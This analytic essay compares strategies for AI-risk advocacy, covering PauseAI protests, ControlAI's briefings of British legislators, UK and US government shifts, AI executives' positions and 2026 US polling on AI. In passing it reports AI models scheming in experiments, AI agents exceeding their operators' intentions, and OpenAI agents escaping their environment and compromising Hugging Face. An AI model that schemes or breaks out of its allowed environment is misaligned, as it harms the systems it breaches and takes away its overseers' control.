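Stop AI practices civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids its members. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an activist's alleged threat. Transformer reported that the activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in 2026, an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about MIRI's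 book. These cases support Leicht's warning that the public will hold moderate groups responsible for people they don't control.

### Spending on campaigns and on research

Gates's claim that grassroots work is underfunded is hard to test for the whole field, but the budgets of individual organizations give some idea. MIRI's is a useful example because MIRI does both kinds of work. It can be compared with the budgets of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI (*2025 Fundraiser*), and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI (*Our funding*).

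| Organization | Work | Amount | What the amount covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PauseAI | Organizing | Under $0.6 million | All spending, 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI US | Organizing and lobbying | About $0.3 million | One year, as planned for 2025 |
| MIRI | Outreach | $3.2 million | Projection for 2026 |
| MIRI | Research, including most policy work | $2.3 million | Projection for 2026 |
| Forethought | Research | $3.9 million | Sum sought from donors |
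| Epoch AI | Research | $22.7 million | One grant, October 2026 |

The Epoch grant, from Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy Coefficient Giving, is about 38 times what PauseAI spent in three years. The grant is unusually large, and Epoch does not work directly on making AI safe, so it is not typical of funding for safety research. More surprisingly, MIRI expected to spend more on outreach than on research, and its outreach budget for one year is more than five times PauseAI's three-year total. These figures therefore support Gates's claim much more strongly for organizing members than for publicity.

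Even MIRI had trouble raising money for its new direction. It sought $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser, its first in six years, and raised just over $1.8 million. But MIRI expected to start 2026 with at least $10 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, while PauseAI had only months of funding left.

Donors may have looked at grassroots organizing and decided that it doesn't work. PauseAI US points out that many charitable funds exclude political organizations, so some donors cannot fund organizing even if they like it. Budgets also understate how much effort goes into organizing. Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay, and the German volunteer who travels from city to city to start new groups is also unpaid.

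## How policymakers and executives come to take catastrophic AI risk seriously

Advocates can also take their argument directly to decision-makers. Many policymakers and executives now say that AI could be catastrophic, but being "convinced" can mean four different things: having heard of the risk, believing in it, saying so publicly, or sacrificing political support or commercial advantage to act on it. A minister might defy her party, for instance, and an executive might delay a product or give up a lead over competitors.

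People don't always take these steps in order. A politician can sign a statement without thinking hard about it, because a trusted colleague signed. A president can set up an AI task force three weeks after calling its worst danger a hoax.

### Where legislators stop

Many British legislators still knew little about AI in 2025. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met for ControlAI were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using ChatGPT for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. MPs typically have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems.

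Some members of Congress and their staff also knew little about AI. In a later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress in early 2025. The member did not know that people can't easily interpret what goes on inside a large language model. The director of another member's district office asked for material explaining what a data center is. Neither yet knew enough to consider the argument for catastrophic risk, let alone reject it.

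Others heard the argument but didn't accept it. One parliamentarian said that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Some suspected that chief executives talk about danger to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak freely, and some employees of AI companies were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

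Belief is the hardest step to observe. García Martínez warns that legislators are too polite to tell a visitor the meeting was a waste of time. She therefore watches what they do afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague, sponsoring an event or signing a public statement.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI's campaign is the best-documented attempt to move legislators through these steps. It began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to legislators cold, followed up until somebody answered, and ended meetings by asking whether a colleague might be interested. A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, and two advisers usually attend.

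García Martínez starts by handing the legislator the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk and letting them read the list of names, because a policy adviser has little authority to claim on her own that AI might cause extinction. Then she explains that developers grow AI systems from data and do not fully understand the result, and she describes experiments in which models schemed. She points out that a company must show that a drug or a bridge is safe before people use it. Finally, she asks the legislator to sign ControlAI's own statement. Its signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They declare that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

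By February 2026 García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings, including 140 first briefings. Parliamentarians attended 126 of these briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. By early May 125 parliamentarians had signed, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The article comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, so its praise deserves some caution.

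About one in three of the legislators ControlAI met had signed by May 2025. A year later the overall share was 48.5 percent, counting only people who had not signed before their meeting. If both figures are right, well over half of those who first met ControlAI in the second year must have signed. García Martínez thinks the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because signing felt riskier alone, and that after 40 or 50, supporters began recruiting one another. This fits Fournes's observation that people feel safer holding an opinion that others share.

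The signature totals give less support to her claim that the message is spreading faster and faster. The campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025, about a year after it began, which is roughly eight a month. It added 25 more over the next five months, or five a month. Debates and questions in Parliament increased that winter, so existing supporters may have become more active while new ones joined more slowly.

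The share who signed also covers only legislators who accepted an invitation to discuss AI risk, and they are probably more receptive than those who ignored it. The signatories in the Commons make up only about 7 percent of MPs.

### What the signatures led to

A backbencher risks little by signing. She cites other people's warning about extinction rather than making her own, and she asks the government for something it has already promised. Most peers risk even less, since they sit for life and never face voters.

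The campaign later asked for more. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI contributed to the draft, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, who had standing but no government posts to lose. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was a private member's bill, and these rarely become law.

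125 legislators asked the government to keep a promise, more than 70 asked for a ban it opposed, and 11 put their names to a specific emergency power. The three lists may not overlap much, but judging by the numbers, many people seem to stop between the third step and the fourth.

ControlAI also helped bring about two debates in the House of Lords and, according to Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. This is a lot of attention for an organization with about three people working on British legislators. lgonza's comparison with eight other British campaigns also favors ControlAI. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians, a much slower rate than ControlAI's.

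The same comparison is less encouraging about results. Of the eight campaigns, the two that stand out for what followed them did not rely mainly on private briefings. The Big Ask, run by Friends of the Earth, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and Britain passed its Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch. The People's Pledge, which lgonza credits with contributing to constitutional change, used public pressure to campaign for an EU referendum. However, both campaigns dealt with issues much more familiar than AI risk, and ControlAI's campaign was only 16 months old when lgonza assessed it.

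### How the British government changed course

The British government has changed its mind about catastrophic risk more visibly than Parliament has, first in 2023 and again in 2026. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, recounts that in 2022 the government preferred to let existing regulators oversee how AI was used and to avoid rules for the technology itself. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak published a government analysis of AI's dangers that drew on the intelligence services. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he listed biological weapons, terrorism and, as the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity losing control of AI.

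Experts and executives seem to have influenced Sunak more than voters did. He announced an international AI summit in June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Policymakers were then "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). ChatGPT was also new, and policymakers would have had to respond to its success even without the statement. But Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the summit a success that voters were unlikely to notice, which is evidence against the idea that Sunak was answering public demand.

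Despite this alarm, the government did not adopt binding rules. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that three years later, under a different party, ministers were still struggling to agree on how far regulation should go. Sunak's more lasting achievement was an institute inside the government, now called the AI Security Institute, where researchers could look for dangers in AI models away from the industry's conflicts of interest (Time, *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025).

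That institute helped bring about the second change. In late November 2026 its directors wrote to Burnham that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. They added, according to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, that clear evidence of AI systems improving themselves might come only after the process had begun. On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI away from bad actors. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

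Burnham had turned down the superintelligence ban less than three months earlier, which makes it possible to compare the likely causes. The evidence is strongest for incidents and the advice of his own institute. Over the summer, AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself. As AI minister, Narayan told Parliament about these cases on September 7 (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In late November, a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

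Warnings from AI companies' staff got UK Prime Minister Burnham's attention. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that he faced questions in the Commons in September after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 percent. Burnham acknowledged risks to national security but did not change policy. Two days before his November statement, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his view of the danger to conversations with lab leaders and the institute.

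The Prime Minister's Office mentioned neither ControlAI nor Sobel's bill. ControlAI had briefed staff in that office, but that was before Burnham took over in July. The 70 legislators, however, had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and he later promised something similar. They may have given him the idea, or he may have used the most obvious forum.

The evidence that polls persuade decision-makers is the weakest. García Martínez brings a YouGov survey to her briefings in which 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. She says legislators generally receive it well, though some care about polls more than others. But Burnham remarked on how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July, so public attention may have made it easier for him to speak.

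His announcement goes beyond the third step, since a cabinet committee and a place at the top of the G20 agenda take up a government's time. But he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, and did not order any of them to slow down.

### Trump's changing statements

President Donald Trump's position is harder to read. On September 14, 2026, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). Yet on October 4, days after AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him, he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*).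 On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

These statements don't contradict one another, so they don't show that he came to believe in catastrophic risk and then stopped. The "hoax" was the destruction of humanity, while guardrails might be for cyberattacks, fraud or harm to children. He may have spent some effort on managing AI without ever taking the risk of extinction seriously.

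The causes are just as uncertain. Company researchers were issuing stark warnings in the same month as Trump's "hoax" remark, so their immediate effect on him can't have been large. Electoral pressure is another possible cause. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and other progressives began pushing for a ban on superintelligence in September, and that Sanders said candidates had to start talking about the issue. Trump sounded most open to guardrails around the November midterm elections and firmly rejected regulation about two weeks later. That timing would make sense if he was managing an election issue, but the pattern is based on only three or four remarks, and he may have been speaking to different audiences.

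China is the one recurring reason officials give for not restraining AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Trump attached the same condition to guardrails. An official who reasons this way could fully accept the case for catastrophic risk and still refuse to act without China. Another briefing on the danger would not help much, but evidence that China would accept and keep an agreement might.

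### What belief changes for executives

Executives and senior scientists at AI companies often say more about the danger than politicians do. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a great leap in ability.

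Pachocki may still have been sincere, since a company that stops alone may give up its lead without making anyone much safer. Its leaders may even think that stopping would increase the danger, because a less careful company would take the lead. In that situation, believing in the risk changes what a company would accept as part of an agreement much more than what it does alone.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an agreement of this sort. Laboratories would set evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2015 Altman had told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI,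 so he has changed what he says is possible. But the proposal commits OpenAI to little until others accept it.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that such a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text.

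Kaplan's objection seems right, and publishing the scores is a substantive response. Still, the two companies could not immediately agree on what to measure, even though the leaders of both say they fear the outcome. They would also need a way to check each other's figures and a response to any company that refused to join.

How executives respond to proposed laws is a better test of what they will give up for their beliefs. Competition explains why a company won't stop alone, but it is a weaker excuse for opposing a rule that binds its American competitors too. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, and within fifteen months he was lobbying against what AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls a minor safety provision. In 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in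 several states. A company could sincerely object to the details of a bill, or worry that state laws don't apply to Chinese laboratories. But it may also lobby against safety rules even after advocates have persuaded its chief executive that the risk is serious.

Executives sometimes act on AI risk even when it slows their companies' work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's leaders had known the theoretical argument for AI risk for years, so the incident probably explains why they paused when they did.

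### Whether campaigners cost experts their credibility

Leicht warns that experts get blamed for what protesters do. If he is right, anyone who wants to pursue both strategies at once has a serious problem, because every march makes it harder for experts to persuade decision-makers afterward.

This effect is hard to find in Britain in 2026, which is a reasonable place to look. PauseAI held its largest London protests yet in February and November. Over the same period ControlAI gained signatures, and Burnham made his announcement nine days after the weekend of the second march. ControlAI also combined the two methods by giving its British subscribers a tool, which they used to send more than 10,000 emails to politicians. These emails alone produced five to ten signatures, lgonza estimates. They were much less effective than the briefings, but there was no sign of a backlash. However, emails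 are less confrontational than marches, and the experts might have done even better without the protesters. A proper test would compare how officials respond to the same expert with and without a crowd outside.

American critics have also targeted experts' funders. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Open Philanthropy in November 2025 for funding work on AI risk. The foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". It had mainly funded research and policy work, the respectable kind that Leicht wants to protect. Opponents can try to discredit such work by pointing to its donors, even if nobody is protesting.

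Protesters can also help moderates by making their proposals look more reasonable in comparison, as PauseAI US hopes to do. In 2023, companies and researchers were promoting responsible scaling policies, under which a company keeps building more powerful models but adds safeguards as the models reach certain levels of ability. One group behind the idea called it a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, a description it could hardly have used if nobody had been demanding a moratorium.

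### Whether insiders say too little

The people who wanted a moratorium were unhappy about being used in this way. In a 2023 essay, Leahy and Gabe accused insiders of lying by publicly promoting whatever seemed feasible while privately believing that work on artificial general intelligence should stop. They also had a practical complaint, which was that people kept telling them most of the safety community disagreed with them. If insiders all stay silent until a stronger position becomes respectable, their silence helps prevent that.

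A commenter on the essay cited Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 as an example. A senator quoted his old line that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. The scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Later that month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction with hundreds of others, which he evidently found easier than raising extinction on his own before senators.

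Other commenters thought the charge of lying went too far, since someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody, provided they don't hide that they would prefer $20. Another suggested a simpler explanation for the insiders' silence, that many of them may not have believed all progress should stop. The essay gives no way to tell these people apart from those who were hiding their views.

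ControlAI's experience supports the essay on the use of frank language. When its staff first showed their statement to MPs and parliamentary staffers, they heard that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred legislators signed it. A milder statement might have attracted more names, but there was none for comparison.

ControlAI was frank with legislators about extinction from the first meeting, but less direct about policy. It first asked them to support binding regulation, then a ban on superintelligence as they came to understand the issue. This resembles the gradual approach that Leahy and Gabe criticized, except that legislators had heard the full warning and could see for themselves that regulation might not be enough.

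## Public concern about AI and whether it follows political leaders

Mass mobilization depends on voters being able to influence politicians, but political scientists have often found that voters adopt the opinions of politicians they already support. If Americans form their views of AI this way, a campaign could win over the public and then lose it once party leaders take sides, so advocates would do better to start with the leaders. The United States is a good place to test this because pollsters there have asked about AI since 2023 and leaders of the two parties now say different things about it.

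### What Americans have told pollsters since 2023

Many Americans were ready to call AI a grave danger before party leaders had said much about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 US voters, 70 percent of whom agreed with the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk. YouGov conducted the survey for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. Agreeing with the statement required no sacrifice, yet only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in 2024.

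Two polls also found that most adults think AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that, among US adults surveyed from February 17 to 23, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow, and 16 percent were not sure. The AP-NORC Center put a similar question to 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, and 64 percent chose "too fast" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

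These results look almost identical, but nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents picked "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", while one in six of Pew's was unsure. If Pew's unsure respondents had been forced to choose, between 63 and 79 percent of its whole sample would have said "too quickly". AP-NORC's figure is at the bottom of that range, so the two polls provide no evidence that more people thought AI was moving too fast in September than in February, despite the summer's incidents with AI agents.

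People may still have become more worried without changing their answer to this question. Someone who already thought AI was moving too fast in February would give the same answer in September even if she had become more alarmed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from September 18 to 21, describes concerns as rising quickly.

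Answers to general questions about AI are weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, because a person could call AI bad for society on account of cheating in schools. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 percent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

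AP-NORC came closer to the subject by asking what the government should prioritize. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The two worries can be hard to separate even in one person. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." If many worried people feel equally powerless, that would help explain why the Australian staffer in PauseAI's story had never heard from a constituent about AI.

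Large majorities also support regulation. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27 and found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). This question is better than most because it includes a downside, although few respondents would notice slower AI development as much as a higher tax bill.

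### How little AI weighed in the midterm elections

Two weeks after its September poll, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues mattered most to their vote. EconoTimes reports that 85 percent counted the economy among the most important, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the war with Iran, and 35 percent AI. In September, about 80 percent had wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, more than twice the share who now counted AI among the most important issues for their vote.

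Even 35 percent probably overstates how much AI affected votes. Respondents could name several issues as most important, and on average they named more than three of those five, so they could include AI without ranking it above grocery prices.

Other pollsters ranked the top issues in much the same order. In a Pew survey, 84 percent of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). At Gallup, the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

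The Associated Press also surveyed about 80,000 people who voted, across all 50 states, PBS News reported on election night. About 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including health care, the war and AI, so few voters can have put AI first.

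Data center construction was the AI issue that came closest to deciding votes. Gallup found that 30 percent of registered voters rated it extremely important, and large majorities of midterm voters opposed a data center in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In Ohio, those opponents favored Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won the Senate race, but he also did well among people who rated the economy badly (CBS News, 2026). Voters who oppose a local data center aren't necessarily worried that AI could cause human extinction.

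If they acted together, a third of adults would be a far larger constituency than the corn growers who keep their subsidies. But people who care about AI may not know which party to reward. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same week, gave Democrats a significant advantage. The results may differ because AP-NORC let people say that they trusted both parties equally or neither, and more than half did. AP-NORC's figures gave politicians little reason to expect AI to win or lose them many votes.

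These polls show that most Americans already want AI development to slow down and AI to stay under human control, so it is less urgent for advocates to convince more of them that AI is dangerous. But they lack a reason to vote or write letters about the issue, and organizers can work on that more directly than publicists can.

### How voters take cues from leaders

That advice assumes that people's opinions will stay put while organizers work. The political scientist John Zaller gave a reason for doubt in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people know little about most policies, so they rely on elite cues, signals from trusted leaders or parties that tell them what to think. In Zaller's model, a message changes someone's opinion only if she receives it and then accepts it:

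P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept given receive)

How likely a person is to receive a political message depends mainly on how closely she follows politics. She is more likely to accept it if it fits her existing loyalties, or if she doesn't know enough to notice that it doesn't. People who follow politics closely therefore receive more messages, but they are also better at recognizing and rejecting those from the other side.

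Suppose a leading Democrat calls for a ban on superintelligence. The numbers below are invented to show how the model works.

| Voter | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it, if received | Chance of changing opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attentive Democrat | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Inattentive Democrat | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Attentive Republican | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Inattentive Republican | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

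The attentive Republican is four times as likely as the inattentive one to hear about the ban, but slightly less likely to come to support it, because he knows who proposed it. Support differs by 48 points between the attentive Democrat and the attentive Republican, but by only 6 between the inattentive ones. If a leading Republican endorsed the same ban, the attentive Republican's chance of accepting it might rise to 0.7, the same as the attentive Democrat's, and the gap between them would close.

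Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. When leaders of both parties backed the war, liberals and conservatives who followed politics closely tended to back it too. After the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against the war and attentive conservatives mostly did not.

A poll taken at one moment can't show who is following whom. If Democrats agree with a Democratic candidate about AI, they may have chosen her for her views or picked up the views from her. Gabriel Lenz dealt with this problem in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) by using repeated surveys of the same people. In the 2000 presidential race, for example, George W. Bush's plan to let workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market became a prominent issue. Few voters changed candidates over it. More often they learned where Bush and Al Gore stood, then moved towards the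 position of the one they already preferred.

Lenz found that voters do judge politicians on performance, such as how the economy is doing. A government that lets an AI-assisted attack shut down benefit payments might therefore lose votes, even among people who would never choose a candidate based on AI policy.

Experiments can test the effect of endorsements more directly, because a researcher can attach different endorsers to the same policy. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Strong Republicans, and people who knew little about politics, tended to follow him in either direction. But Bullock, in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), found that real information about a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as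 party cues did. Neither study was about AI. Since few people know much about AI policy, Barber and Pope's result is probably the better guide to how a typical voter would respond to a one-line endorsement. If the voter had first heard a proper explanation of the policy, Bullock's result would probably be the better guide.

### Whether opinion on AI has followed party leaders

Americans' worries about AI have become more partisan since 2023. The table's figures on extinction come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, those on serious risks from the YouGov poll of September 18 to 21, and those on pace from Labow.

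| Share who are worried | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| Consider AI's risks very serious, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| Think AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

Conservatives' concern about extinction was almost exactly what it had been three years earlier. Two measurements can't rule out that it rose and then fell back in between. If it didn't, there was no decline for Trump to have caused by calling the fear of extinction a hoax that September, and all of the new gap between conservatives and liberals comes from a change among liberals.

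It is harder to say which leaders liberals could have been following. Bernie Sanders warned the public about existential risk during 2026. The wider push by progressive Democrats for a ban on superintelligence began only in September, too late to explain much of the rise YouGov had measured by that month. YouGov's two readings also can't show whether liberals started worrying before or after Sanders spoke. Most liberals may instead have heard the warnings from scientists and company staff.

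Liberals may also have reacted against Trump, whom they dislike. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and has been close to the industry since. In Zaller's terms, hearing Trump dismiss a danger gives attentive liberals a reason to take it more seriously. Or AI may be one of many issues that trouble people more when the other party is in power. Saad found that Democrats considered most issues in the midterms more important than Republicans did, so their greater worry about AI may have little to do with what anyone said about it.

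Republicans have not simply adopted Trump's position either. In AP-NORC's September poll, which began interviews ten days after his remark, 54 percent of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast. They were about as likely as Democrats to want the government to keep AI under human control, but they put more weight on competing with countries such as China, Trump's stated reason for not slowing down. Some may have accepted his reason but not his conclusion, although they may have felt that way about China before he said anything. Voters in general have not just copied their leaders' level of concern, since Reuters and Ipsos found in October that most thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

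Party cues may have been weak on AI so far because few people trust either party to deal with it. In AP-NORC's poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. The cues could strengthen if the parties adopt clear and opposite positions, as they have on climate change. Polls from 2026 can't show whether Republicans would still want slower AI after years of hearing their leaders argue against slowing it.

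Outside the United States, opinions on AI were already linked to politics in 2023. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 26 to 28 of that year, using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate and whether they intended to vote for the left or the right.

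That doesn't mean German voters got their opinions from their parties. The researchers assumed in their model that a person's politics could influence her view of AI but not the reverse. This is reasonable, since few people would have chosen a party because of AI in 2023, but it means the results can't be evidence for that direction of influence. A better test would be to tell some people that their own party supports an AI law, tell others that it opposes the same law, and measure how much their answers differ.

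### What people conclude when they hear the argument directly

If people can be persuaded by the argument alone, advocates don't need to wait for a politician to endorse it. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares of MIRI surveyed the audience at a book talk there on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. People answered the same anonymous questions before and after, including how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

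The average estimate rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change. People chose from ranges such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, so the median could only move by whole ranges. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, 9 raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. All these groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers ended up more worried than the experts. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers,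 after about an hour. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might understand human values better. But with only 10 experts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

This audience was very different from the general public. People had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 percent already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Only half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted.

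Even so, the result fits Zaller's model better than it might seem. Everyone in the lecture hall received the message, so the study measured only whether they accepted it. No party leader had told the audience which side to take, and the newcomers had few ready objections. Outside the hall, most people would never hear an hour of argument, and some who did would already know that their party disagreed.

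The study also does not favor mass persuasion over elite persuasion. Most of the British parliamentarians García Martínez briefed were also new to the subject. If explaining the argument directly works best on people who have heard little of it, there is reason to brief legislators as well as hold public talks. A public talk reaches more people per hour, while a briefing reaches someone who can introduce a bill and may later influence her supporters.

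### Whom to persuade first

More than half of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, but few people vote on the issue, so many Republicans have had little reason to learn where Trump stands. A campaign that made AI a leading election issue would teach them his position. Some might then turn against it, as organizers would hope, but the voters Lenz studied more often kept their candidate and changed their mind about the policy. The campaign could make AI more important to voters and lose much of its Republican support as a result.

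Advocates could reduce this danger by winning over some well-known Republicans before AI becomes a major election issue. They would not necessarily need Trump. In Zaller's account, people respond to the mix of messages they hear from their own side, so a few Republican senators or governors who openly wanted limits on AI would make it harder to see the issue as a Democratic one. Conservatives are still fairly receptive, since 44 percent worry about AI ending humanity.

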